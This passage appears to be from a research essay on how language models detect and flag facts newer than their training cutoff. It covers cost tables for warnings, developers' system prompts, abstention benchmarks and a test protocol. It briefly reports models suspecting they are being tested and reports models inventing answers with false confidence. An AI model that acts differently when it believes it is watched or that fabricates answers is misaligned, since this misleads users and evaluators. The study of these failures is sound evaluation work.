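When the model can't search, it can only leave the checking to the user, and its wording affects how long that takes. Suppose the engineer would need 4 minutes to find the rule from scratch. Checking the one number in the labeled analogy takes 1 minute. Checking after a general warning takes 3 minutes, because the engineer doesn't know which part of the answer is doubtful. If either check shows the answer is wrong, finding the right one takes another 4 minutes. An undetected mistake still wastes 10 minutes.

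| Response | Expected cost in minutes | If p = 10% | If p = 40% | If p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 10p | 1.0 | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| General warning | 3 + 4p | 3.4 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Labeled analogy | 1 + 4p | 1.4 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| Abstention | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The plain answer takes the least time when p is below about 17 percent, and abstention takes the least above 75 percent. In between, the labeled analogy is fastest. The general warning is never the fastest, since it always takes 2 minutes more than the labeled analogy. The table assumes the engineer acts on the warning or label. An engineer who ignores it is no better off than with the plain answer.

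### When errors are hard to spot

The loss in the formula has to cover both mistakes that stop a program at once, such as using `thinking_budget`, and mistakes that may go unnoticed for months, such as an ignored `temperature` setting.

If nine mistakes in ten come to light immediately and cost 10 minutes, but the tenth goes unnoticed and eventually costs ten hours, the average loss is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 600 = 69 minutes

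The lookup threshold then falls from 5 percent to 0.7 percent, so the model should look up almost anything that could have changed. If the model can't search, the threshold above which a labeled analogy is better than a plain answer falls from 17 percent to about 1.5 percent. A model that warns only when it thinks its answer is probably wrong is therefore far too confident in cases like this.

Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) takes a similar approach to over-the-counter medicine for children, noting that a small dosing error can do real harm to infants and toddlers. If Claude can search, it should find the product's label and confirm it against an official copy. If it can't search or can't find the label, it should not give a dose from memory, however likely it is to be right, and should point the person to the dosing chart on the label, a pharmacist or the child's doctor.

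### What developers ask of their models

For most subjects, Anthropic asks for something closer to the labeled analogy. In the same prompt, dated 9 November 2026, Anthropic tells Claude Opus 5 to answer as a well-informed person from May 2026 would if talking to someone from today. If asked who holds an office, Claude should give the latest name it knows, note that it may be outdated and suggest a web search. It should neither confirm nor deny claims about later events that it can't verify. This last instruction is meant to prevent mistakes like ChatGPT's denial of Nicolás Maduro's capture.

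The September prompt for a stronger model, published in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), has stricter rules for details. When Claude gives a web address, figure, name or fact it can't verify, it should say so. If it has no real basis for one, it should say it doesn't know "rather than guessing". The same distinction separates ELS 40, where the model has an earlier edition to go on, from the Fairwind Program, where it has almost nothing.

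In both prompts, Anthropic tells Claude to mention its cutoff only when relevant and keep caveats brief, but also to flag any knowledge that newer information could have superseded. These instructions conflict because the last one, read literally, covers nearly every software setting, price and regulation. Anthropic leaves Claude to decide how likely a change must be before mentioning the possibility.

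The public instructions are also incomplete. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that the published versions apply to some chats with web search off. Chats with search on use other versions, which Anthropic doesn't publish, so outsiders can't see what it tells Claude about when to search. Programs that use Claude through the API don't get these prompts.

Sometimes the developer supplies the missing fact. Willison notes that Claude 4.6's system prompt included a statement that Donald Trump was president and gave his inauguration date, because the model would otherwise deny it. Anthropic dropped the statement for Claude 4.7, which has a later cutoff. This works for a few prominent facts, but a system prompt can't list every renamed function.

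OpenAI gives more general guidance in its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave. It asks the assistant to be forthright about its knowledge and confidence, especially where a reasonable user might find something surprising or consequential. It also asks the assistant to weigh the risk of acting on incomplete information against the burden of asking for clarification. This is the lookup comparison in words, except that the model asks the user instead of searching. For ELS 40, asking would help if the engineer had the third edition open and could paste in the relevant page.

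OpenAI has since revised the document. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. The second change matters for subjects newer than the training data because a model that hasn't learned a recent fact can mistake it for a false premise. An October revision, described in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, organized the guidance around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency.

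### Why constant warnings carry no information

A common objection to warnings is that users will stop reading them. The objection is right when a model attaches the same warning to every answer. If 10 percent of the model's answers are out of date, so are 10 percent of the answers with warnings, and the warning doesn't help the user tell which ones.

A selective warning is different. Suppose the model warns on 80 percent of its outdated answers and 10 percent of its current ones. The chance that an answer with a warning is out of date is

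(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10) ≈ 47%

and for an answer without one it is about 2 percent. The user now knows which answers to check. The silence is informative too, which is easy to overlook.

Models differ in how selectively they express doubt. When Kim and colleagues reminded models that their training data had a cutoff, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more than five times as likely to answer "uncertain" for recent citations as for older ones, while GPT-5.1 was less than twice as likely. A user would learn much more from Claude's doubts, even though GPT-5.1 expressed doubt more often.

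A warning's content can also make it informative. A note like "The 5 mm figure comes from the second edition" is useful to the engineer even if the model adds one to every answer about standards, because each note names a different fact to check. A general notice that models have a cutoff informs first-time users, but the product could display it once instead of having the model repeat it.

Developers also have a commercial reason to cut warnings. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", citing feedback from users. The feedback suggests that people find caveats irritating, but an irritating caveat can still be useful. A developer who responded by removing all caveats would also lose the ones that identify an outdated answer.

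### Reasoning training and abstention

Training can work against what developers ask a model to do. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions without a definite answer, drawn from 20 datasets. One category, "stale" questions, covers things that changed after the models' training. Other categories include questions with false premises or missing information. The main measure was recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstained.

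Abstention included expressing uncertainty, adding a caveat or giving a partial answer, so a good score doesn't show whether a model gave the general warning, the labeled analogy or a plain "I don't know". A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored the responses and agreed with human labels 88 percent of the time.

Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. On the stale questions, models that got more of the ordinary questions right tended to abstain less often when they should have.

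Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the chat models they came from to isolate the effect of reasoning training. The pairs were DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. Abstention was 24 percent lower in the reasoning models on average, and it was lower even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on. When the researchers let s1.1 reason for longer before answering, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed flat or got worse. The reasoning often contained expressions of doubt that were missing from the final answer.

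The likely cause is the reward. In this kind of training, a developer rewards answers that a program can verify as correct. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and an abstention earn 0, a guess with probability q of being right earns q on average. Guessing then beats abstaining however small q is. Deducting k points for a wrong answer changes the average to

q − k × (1 − q)

which is above zero only when q > k / (1 + k). With a deduction of 3 points, a guess pays only if it is more than 75 percent likely to be right. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest the reward as an explanation but didn't test a penalty like this one. They did find that a system prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model, with little increase in needless abstention.

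A question is stale if its answer changed after the model was trained, and a model without search can't know whether that happened. To flag every stale question, it would also have to flag many whose answers might have changed but didn't.

The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later evidence is mixed. Claude Sonnet 4 declined nearly all questions about events after its cutoff. On the Vietnamese addresses, reasoning hurt one Claude model when the question had no hint and helped another when the question included a date. None of these results isolates the effect of reasoning training, since no one compared the same model before and after that training.

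### How teaching new facts can weaken abstention

*SEAT* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning a model on missing facts can make it worse at abstaining when it still lacks the answer. The researchers started with two small models that abstained properly, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They fine-tuned each on three sets of new facts, two fictional and one from news reports of early 2025, and then asked questions that no model could answer.

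With ordinary fine-tuning, both models learned the new facts perfectly, but their abstention rate, as judged by humans, fell to zero on all three sets. LoRA, a method that takes less compute and trains a small add-on to the weights, left the rate between 0 and 15 percent.

In one example, the researchers asked Llama whose death Kevin Farrell announced on 21 April 2025. The answer is Pope Francis, but the model's training ended before then. At first it said it wasn't aware of any such announcement. After LoRA fine-tuning on unrelated fictional facts, it named Ringo Starr.

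Shen and colleagues think that fine-tuning shifts the model's internal states so that unknown subjects start to look like known ones. Their remedy has two parts. They freeze a random 80 percent of the weights, which limits how far the model can drift. They also copy each training example, replace its subject with an invented one, and penalize the model for responding to the copy differently from the original model:

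total loss = loss on the new facts + γ × difference from the original model on the altered examples

Here γ sets the strength of the penalty. If the model is learning facts about one company, the penalty discourages it from acting as though it had also learned about a company with a similar name.

With both parts, the models abstained on 95 to 100 percent of the unanswerable questions and still learned nearly all the new facts. They also recalled ordinary facts correctly about 99 percent of the time, so they weren't refusing everything. With the next best method, which mixed other data into the training, models abstained on 49 to 81 percent of the unanswerable questions.

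These models are small and narrowly fine-tuned, and a large developer can include examples of abstention in post-training. The risk is more immediate for a company that fine-tunes an open model on its own documentation. The model might learn that the Interactions API now returns `steps` and, as a side effect, start inventing requirements for the Fairwind Program. Supplying the documentation in the prompt avoids this risk because it doesn't change the weights.

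## How to test whether a model notices

A model can answer a question about a new subject correctly without noticing that the subject is new. For example, Google kept the name `response.text` when it replaced its Python library for Gemini, so a model trained only on the old library would still use the right name to read a reply. If 40 percent of a new version's rules carry over from the old one, a model that notices no changes can score 40 percent on a test of the new version.

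A model can do well on a test made up only of new subjects by doubting everything. One experiment in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* used 2,000 claims, all false, and every briefing the researchers gave a model made it believe the claims less. They point out that this measures a fall in belief, not an ability to tell true from false. Another experiment included 40 true claims, which let the researchers see a harm they would have missed with false claims alone. A briefing on persuasion tactics lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's average rating of the true claims from 5.26 to 4.82 out of 7 and didn't lower its rating of the false ones.

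A test of novelty detection therefore needs old subjects as well as new ones. The detection rate is the share of new subjects on which the model warns the user or looks something up, and the false-alarm rate is the share of old, unchanged subjects on which it does the same. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026), a study of how well models match names across writing systems, combines two such rates into a single measure of sensitivity:

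d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. A model that warns at random has a d′ of 0, however often it warns.

This can change how two models compare. After *HALLMARK*'s reminder about cutoffs, GPT-5.1 answered "uncertain" for 94 percent of recent citations and 53 percent of older ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for 49 and 9 percent. If the recent citations count as new subjects, d′ is about 1.5 for GPT-5.1 and 1.3 for Claude. The two models separated recent from older citations about equally well, but GPT-5.1 expressed doubt far more readily. A developer might be able to correct that with a different prompt, which wouldn't help if the model couldn't tell recent citations from older ones.

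### Four matched groups

Even a high d′ doesn't show why a model warned. It might have reacted only to an unfamiliar name. Four groups of questions can separate the possible reasons. The examples below suit GPT-6 Astra, whose training text ends on 30 April 2026.

| Group | Example | Good response without search | Rival explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old and unchanged | How does a program read the text of a reply in `google-genai`? | A plain answer | The model doubts everything |
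| Old but changed | Which part of an Interactions API response holds the output? | The rule it knows, with a note that the format may have changed | The model reacts only to unfamiliar names |
| New and real | Which thinking levels does Gemini 4 Neon accept? | "I don't know this model, which may be newer than my training" | The model treats whatever it doesn't recognize as fake |
| Invented | Which thinking levels does Gemini 4 Cobalt accept? | The same as for Neon | The model accepts any name in a question |

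Without search, the model can't distinguish Neon from the made-up Cobalt, so the same reply is right for both. With search, it should answer the question about Neon from Google's documentation and report that it can't find Cobalt. If it lists thinking levels for Cobalt, it is taking them from another Gemini model.

The pattern across the groups is more informative than any single rate. Each figure in this illustration is the share of questions on which a model without search warns the user.

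| Behavior | Unchanged | Changed | New and real | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never notices | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Doubts everything | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Notices only unfamiliar names | 5% | 5% | 90% | 90% |
| Notices changed rules too | 5% | 80% | 90% | 90% |

Without the changed group, a test could not distinguish the last two rows. Denials should be counted separately, because a model that calls Neon fictional has reacted to the name but drawn the wrong conclusion.

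The groups should match in topic, length and phrasing, but they can be matched too closely. If Google was equally likely to rename either of two fields, and nothing in the prompt shows which one it renamed, a model has no basis for warning about only one of them. The unchanged group should therefore include two kinds of question. Some should cover rules that hardly ever change, such as what Python's `len` function does, where any warning is a false alarm. Others should cover things that could have changed but didn't, such as the wards in *ViAdminShift* that Vietnam's reform left unchanged. A warning about one of these is a mistake only if the model had a way to check, such as a search tool or a project file with version numbers.

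Some of the unchanged subjects should also be obscure, because otherwise a model that reacts to rarity would appear to notice newness. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) takes this precaution in a test of invented places. Alongside made-up countries such as Karvistan, it includes the real countries Nauru, which is little known, and Vanuatu, whose name sounds a bit invented.

### Making sure that a subject is new to the model

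Dated release notes are the best place to start looking for changes to test. The first public mention of a change must come after the model's training data ends, and that data can run months past the "reliable" cutoff. Changes are often announced before they take effect. Google announced the move from `outputs` to `steps` almost three weeks before the new format became the default, so a model whose training text ends between the two dates could have learned about it.

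Previews and leaks can still put a subject into the training data early, so a tester should also probe what the model knows. Asking the model whether it knows the subject is a poor way to do this. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, found that a model's reports about its own knowledge reflect how well documented that kind of subject usually is, not what that model has learned.

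Their main method was to ask 36 models an open question about each of 4,685 people, tools and other subjects. Each question gave the subject's name and a short description, and the model could answer "unknown". Another model gave credit only for a specific, correct fact that nobody could guess from the description. An open question is fairer than a question about one particular fact, because a model may know a subject well and still not know the fact the tester chose.

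Li and Shi also put made-up subjects through the same process. Models earned credit no more than 2 percent of the time for invented people and artifacts, and 6 percent of the time for invented papers, because a descriptive title makes guessing easier. If a model earns credit for a supposedly new subject clearly more often than for invented ones, the subject probably isn't new to it.

Each model needs its own check for what it already recognizes. *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage* (2026) used four recent disasters but scored each model only on those it failed to recognize in text-only questions. Some questions gave the event's name, and others gave its place, month, year and type. Questions that describe an institution without naming it would help with a renamed one such as CAISSI, which a model may know well under its old name.

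For a changed rule, the tester should also confirm that the model knows the old version, since it can't be expected to notice a change to a rule it never learned. The tester should then add "as of November 2026" to the question. If the model now gives the new rule, it had already learned the change, and in its earlier mistake it gave the old version by default.

### The two-stage probe

The misinformation study checked both its events and its individual claims. Its main model was GPT-4o-mini, which has an October 2023 cutoff. In the first stage, the researchers asked the model to give the year of each of 20 events, say whether it had reliable knowledge of the event, list any specific facts and rate its confidence from 1 to 5. They kept the eight events for which it reported no reliable knowledge, gave no facts and rated its confidence at 1. It reported reliable knowledge of the other 12,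 with a confidence of 4.

In the second stage, the model judged 800 false claims about the eight remaining events and named the basis for each verdict.

| Basis the model named | Claims |
|---|---|
| No reliable basis | 398 |
| General knowledge | 370 |
| Resemblance to a known conspiracy theory | 31 |
| A specific remembered fact | 1 |

Old knowledge can settle many questions about a new event, which the second stage detects and dates alone do not. Only 17 percent of the claims about the 2024 World Economic Forum had no reliable basis, compared with 55 to 63 percent for four of the other events. Conspiracy theories about the Forum were common long before 2024, so the model already had plenty of relevant information.

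Both stages rely on the model's own reports, which is a weakness. The first stage classified Project 2025, a plan for a conservative US administration, as later than the October 2023 cutoff, but the study's own list of true claims dates the project's founding to 2022. Whether the model had learned about the project and failed to report it or had learned very little about it, its report was a bad guide to the date. A tester could keep the second stage but replace the first with release dates and Li and Shi's open question.

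### Pretending to an earlier cutoff

Collecting new subjects is slow. It is quicker to tell a model to act as if its training had ended earlier. The tester can then choose any date and know all the answers in advance.

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao et al., 2025) tests whether a model can answer as if its knowledge ended at an earlier date. It uses 675 questions about facts, 303 about the meanings of words and 689 about events that later developments changed. A model told to answer as if its knowledge ended around 2010 should define "TikTok" as the sound of a clock. With a cutoff of 2018, it should say that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them began after the cutoff.

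Three non-reasoning models averaged 82.5 percent success on facts and 70 percent on words, but only 19.2 percent on the altered events. Reasoning models did much better on the altered events, where DeepSeek-R1 scored about 71 percent and OpenAI's o3 about 51 percent.

The result also depends heavily on the prompt. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 900 historical events that Llama 3.3 70B could date correctly. They gave the model pretend cutoffs from zero to nine years before each event and asked whether the event had ever occurred. A plain instruction worked 72 percent of the time, rising to 89.5 percent when the model first restated its cutoff and recalled a relevant fact from before it. Because the model knew every event, Asai and colleagues attribute the failures to trouble suppressing knowledge.

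Pretending to forget something is nearly the reverse of noticing a gap in knowledge. A model told to forget something still has all it learned about it, and its internal features for familiar names may still turn on. The scoring can also reward the wrong behavior. If asked about an event after the pretended cutoff, the model is scored as correct for answering "No", meaning that the event never happened. An assistant that gave the same answer about Nicolás Maduro's capture would be showing date disbelief.

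*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) avoids pretense by training a model, TypewriterLM, only on historical text. The researchers ask it about 2,344 dated events from 1700 to 2025. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests that later text leaked into the training data. The model's real gap in knowledge makes it useful for studying novelty detection in principle, but we can learn little from it about how today's assistants handle a renamed function.

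### Invented worlds with a stated cutoff

In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) made up 41 events set between 2030 and 2035, including a football World Cup, a British general election and a typhoon, so no model can have learned about them from real news. The work took about 350 hours, and annotators had to edit 35 percent of the people, places and other entities by hand to keep the fictional world consistent.

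The September 2026 study is mainly about teaching models new facts, but it also includes 258 questions that no model should answer. Some are about other invented events, and some ask for details the fictional world doesn't contain, such as the exact temperature during a hurricane. Before any training on the fictional world, Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 81 percent of these questions, Olmo 3 7B on 77 percent and Gemma 3 4B on 67 percent.

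In the data for teaching abstention, the model's stated knowledge cutoff is December 2035. If a question mentions an unknown event in 2033, the preferred reply is that the model has no record of it, while for an event in 2037 it is that the event falls after the cutoff. A novelty test could use the same distinction, because a prominent event unknown to the model is more likely to be made up if it supposedly happened before the cutoff.

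Zheng and colleagues' training experiments also show that accuracy and abstention can diverge. They combined their event data with general training data in several ways and tested Llama 3.1 8B after training it on each combination.

| How they combined the data | Correct on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Switching at every training step | 89.5% | 2.9% |
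| Switching in longer blocks | 77.9% | 82.9% |

Anyone who looked only at accuracy would choose the first model, which almost never admits that it doesn't know.

The invented world has limits as a test of noticing. A date in the 2030s shows that an event is in the future, so a model could abstain based on the year alone. All 258 questions call for abstention, so a model could again score perfectly by always declining. The web has no pages about a fictional typhoon, so a tester who wanted to observe how a model looks things up would have to build fake pages. The events also lack the connected rules that make a new version of a software library hard to use.

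### Private and altered APIs

Private software can be new to every model, even a recently trained one. *Assessing the Answerability of Queries in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used the documentation of NetsPresso, a platform for compressing AI models, and of TorchData, then a beta library. It also used versions of NumPy and Pandas, two popular Python libraries, with reworded keywords and structure.

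Each prompt contained a request and descriptions of three functions, and the model had to classify the request as answerable, partly answerable or unanswerable. The researchers made a request unanswerable by replacing the function it needed with a similar one that didn't help, or by swapping in a request from another dataset. They could make one partly answerable by adding a second request that the listed functions couldn't fulfill. Four programmers labeled the results, and two more checked them independently.

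GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B classified 31 to 37 percent of the requests correctly, about the same as guessing among three options. Fine-tuning raised Gemma to 46.7 percent, the best result. But 492 of the 1,016 requests were unanswerable, so a program with no ability at all that labeled every request unanswerable would have scored 48.4 percent, higher than every model in the test. These models are far behind today's, but overall accuracy can still mislead in this way.

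The design also skips the step where strong agents seem most likely to fail, which is deciding to look for documentation. The prompt already includes the documentation, so the test only shows whether a model can tell that the documentation falls short. When a rule changes, the main trap is that its name still looks familiar, and rewording NumPy's functions removes that trap.

An altered library could keep that trap. A tester could make a private copy of a real library, keep the names, change what one function does, and include a higher version number and a changelog describing the change in the project. A model that writes the old code without opening the changelog has failed to notice, and running the program proves it. This is closer to a real rule change than either of the other substitutes, but it works only for software. For standards and institutions, there is no good substitute for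 real changes with known dates.

### How many warnings are correct

The same detection and false-alarm rates can produce mostly right or mostly wrong warnings, depending on how many questions concern something new. Suppose a model detects 80 percent of new subjects and raises false alarms on 30 percent of old ones. If 10 percent of real questions are about something new, then 1,000 questions produce 80 correct warnings (100 × 0.8) and 270 false ones (900 × 0.3). The share of correct warnings is

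80 / (80 + 270) ≈ 23%

In a test with equal numbers of new and old questions, 73 percent of the same model's warnings would be correct. The test would make the warnings look three times as reliable as they are in use.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Correct warnings if 10% of questions are new |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 23% |
| 100% | 30% | 27% |
| 80% | 15% | 37% |
| 80% | 9% | 50% |

Halving the false alarms would raise the share of flags that are correct much more than perfect detection would, which would barely change it. Whether 23 percent is too low depends on what the model does after flagging a question. If it searches, it makes 350 searches instead of 1,000 and still catches 80 of the 100 new subjects, which is worthwhile when a search takes half a minute. A person who had to check 350 answers by hand to find those 80 would probably give up.

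Very low false-alarm rates are hard to measure. The formula for d′ gives no finite value when the false-alarm rate is zero, so *Same Entity, Different Script* replaces x false alarms in n trials with (x + 0.5)/(n + 1). In one condition a model had a single false alarm in 3,606 trials, and d′ depended more on the correction than on the data. Reporting the hit and false-alarm rates alongside d′ lets readers see this problem.

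### Lookups and the source of errors

A tester should count lookups from the record of the model's tool calls, because the answer may not mention them. The record also shows when each lookup happened. A search before the first draft suggests that the model detected a possible gap in its knowledge, but one made after an error message may only be a response to that message. If a model searches equally often in all four groups, it is searching out of general habit rather than detecting novelty, though that habit may still serve users well.

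Wrong answers are easier to interpret if the tester writes down beforehand what a model would answer if it relied on the most similar thing it knows. For Gemini 4 Neon, that would be `thinking_budget` from older Gemini models. If the errors mostly match this prediction, the model is probably borrowing from what it knows, but if they vary between attempts, it is more likely making up answers.

Most questions should be ones where the correct answer for a similar, older tool, standard or institution is wrong for the new one. A few questions where the older answer is still right provide a comparison. A model that gets 95 percent of those few right and 5 percent of the others has probably been giving the older answer throughout.

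### Hints, suspicion and expiry

The wording of a question can reveal its group, and it can also affect the answer. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) assembled 62,411 invented terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry", from pieces of real ones. Six fairly small models failed to abstain 16.2 percent of the time when asked whether such a thing existed, and 33.4 percent of the time when asked what it meant, which presumes that it exists. All four groups should therefore use the same question forms, and words like "latest" should appear in every group or in none. As a check, the tester can blank out the names and ask another model to guess each question's group, and its guesses should be no better than chance.

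A model might spot invented names by their style, since human raters found the made-up names of events, works and places in *PhantomBench* less specific than rare real ones. Jung and Gonen counted a name as invented if it didn't appear in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. A real product launched last week wouldn't appear there either, so anyone testing for novelty should search the live web and the relevant registries on the day of the test.

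Some models suspect that they are being tested, and Gemini 3 treated the true date as evidence of a test. A list of fifty strange product names would encourage such suspicion. It is better to ask one question per conversation, as part of an ordinary task, without inviting the model to say "I don't know". *LLMLagBench* did invite that answer. Where a model's reasoning is visible, the tester can count the runs that mention a test and report them separately. If the model warns much more often in those runs, its overall score probably exaggerates how often it warns in everyday use.

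Test questions also go out of date. The change from `outputs` to `steps` will no longer be new to a model trained on text from the summer of 2026, and published questions can end up in training data themselves. Zheng and colleagues can move their world's dates forward, turning a hurricane in 2030 into one in 2043, and Jung and Gonen can generate more names. For real subjects, the tester has to keep the questions private and collect new ones from recent release notes. The tester also has to recheck the unchanged group, because any of its rules may have changed since the last test.

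### A protocol

A small team could run the following test on one model:

1. **Set the conditions.** Record the exact model, the end of its training data, the date of the test and any text that the provider adds to the prompt. Plan one run without tools and one with search and project files.
2. **Collect the changes.** Take about 100 changed rules and 100 new names from at least 30 release notes, standards and official announcements. Keep only those whose first public mention came after the training data ends.
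3. **Add the comparison groups.** From the same sources, choose 300 unchanged rules, including obscure ones and some that could easily have changed. Invent 100 names of the same kinds and confirm that none of them exists.
4. **Write the answers first.** For each question, record the correct answer and the answer that the nearest familiar thing would give. Set aside the questions where the two agree as a separate check for borrowing.
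5. **Probe the model's knowledge.** In separate conversations, use open questions to find out what it knows about each subject. Drop new names it can describe and changed rules it can state when given a date. Confirm that it knows the old version of each changed rule and the current version of each unchanged one.
6. **Run the questions.** Use the same wording across groups, one question per conversation, and repeat each one several times. Then repeat the test with today's date in the question, and again with a meaningless phrase of similar length, to separate the effect of the date from the effect of any extra words.
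7. **Score without knowing the groups.** Two people should label a sample of replies as a plain answer, a warning, an abstention or a denial. Count lookups from the tool record, and compare wrong answers with the neighbor's.
8. **Report each group separately.** Give the detection rates for changed rules and new names, the false-alarm rate, d′ and the expected share of correct warnings at a realistic proportion of new questions. With 100 independent questions, a detection rate of 80 percent has a margin of about 8 percentage points either way. With 300, a false-alarm rate of 5 percent has a margin of about 2.5. Questions from the same release tend to succeed or fail together, so the real margins are wider. Resampling whole releases instead of single questions gives a fairer estimate.
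9. **Repeat with a later model.** Once a model from the same family has learned the new rules, ask it the same questions. Its warnings on those questions should mostly disappear. If they don't, the original warnings may have been a response to something else in the questions, such as an odd name or a topic that always gets a caveat.
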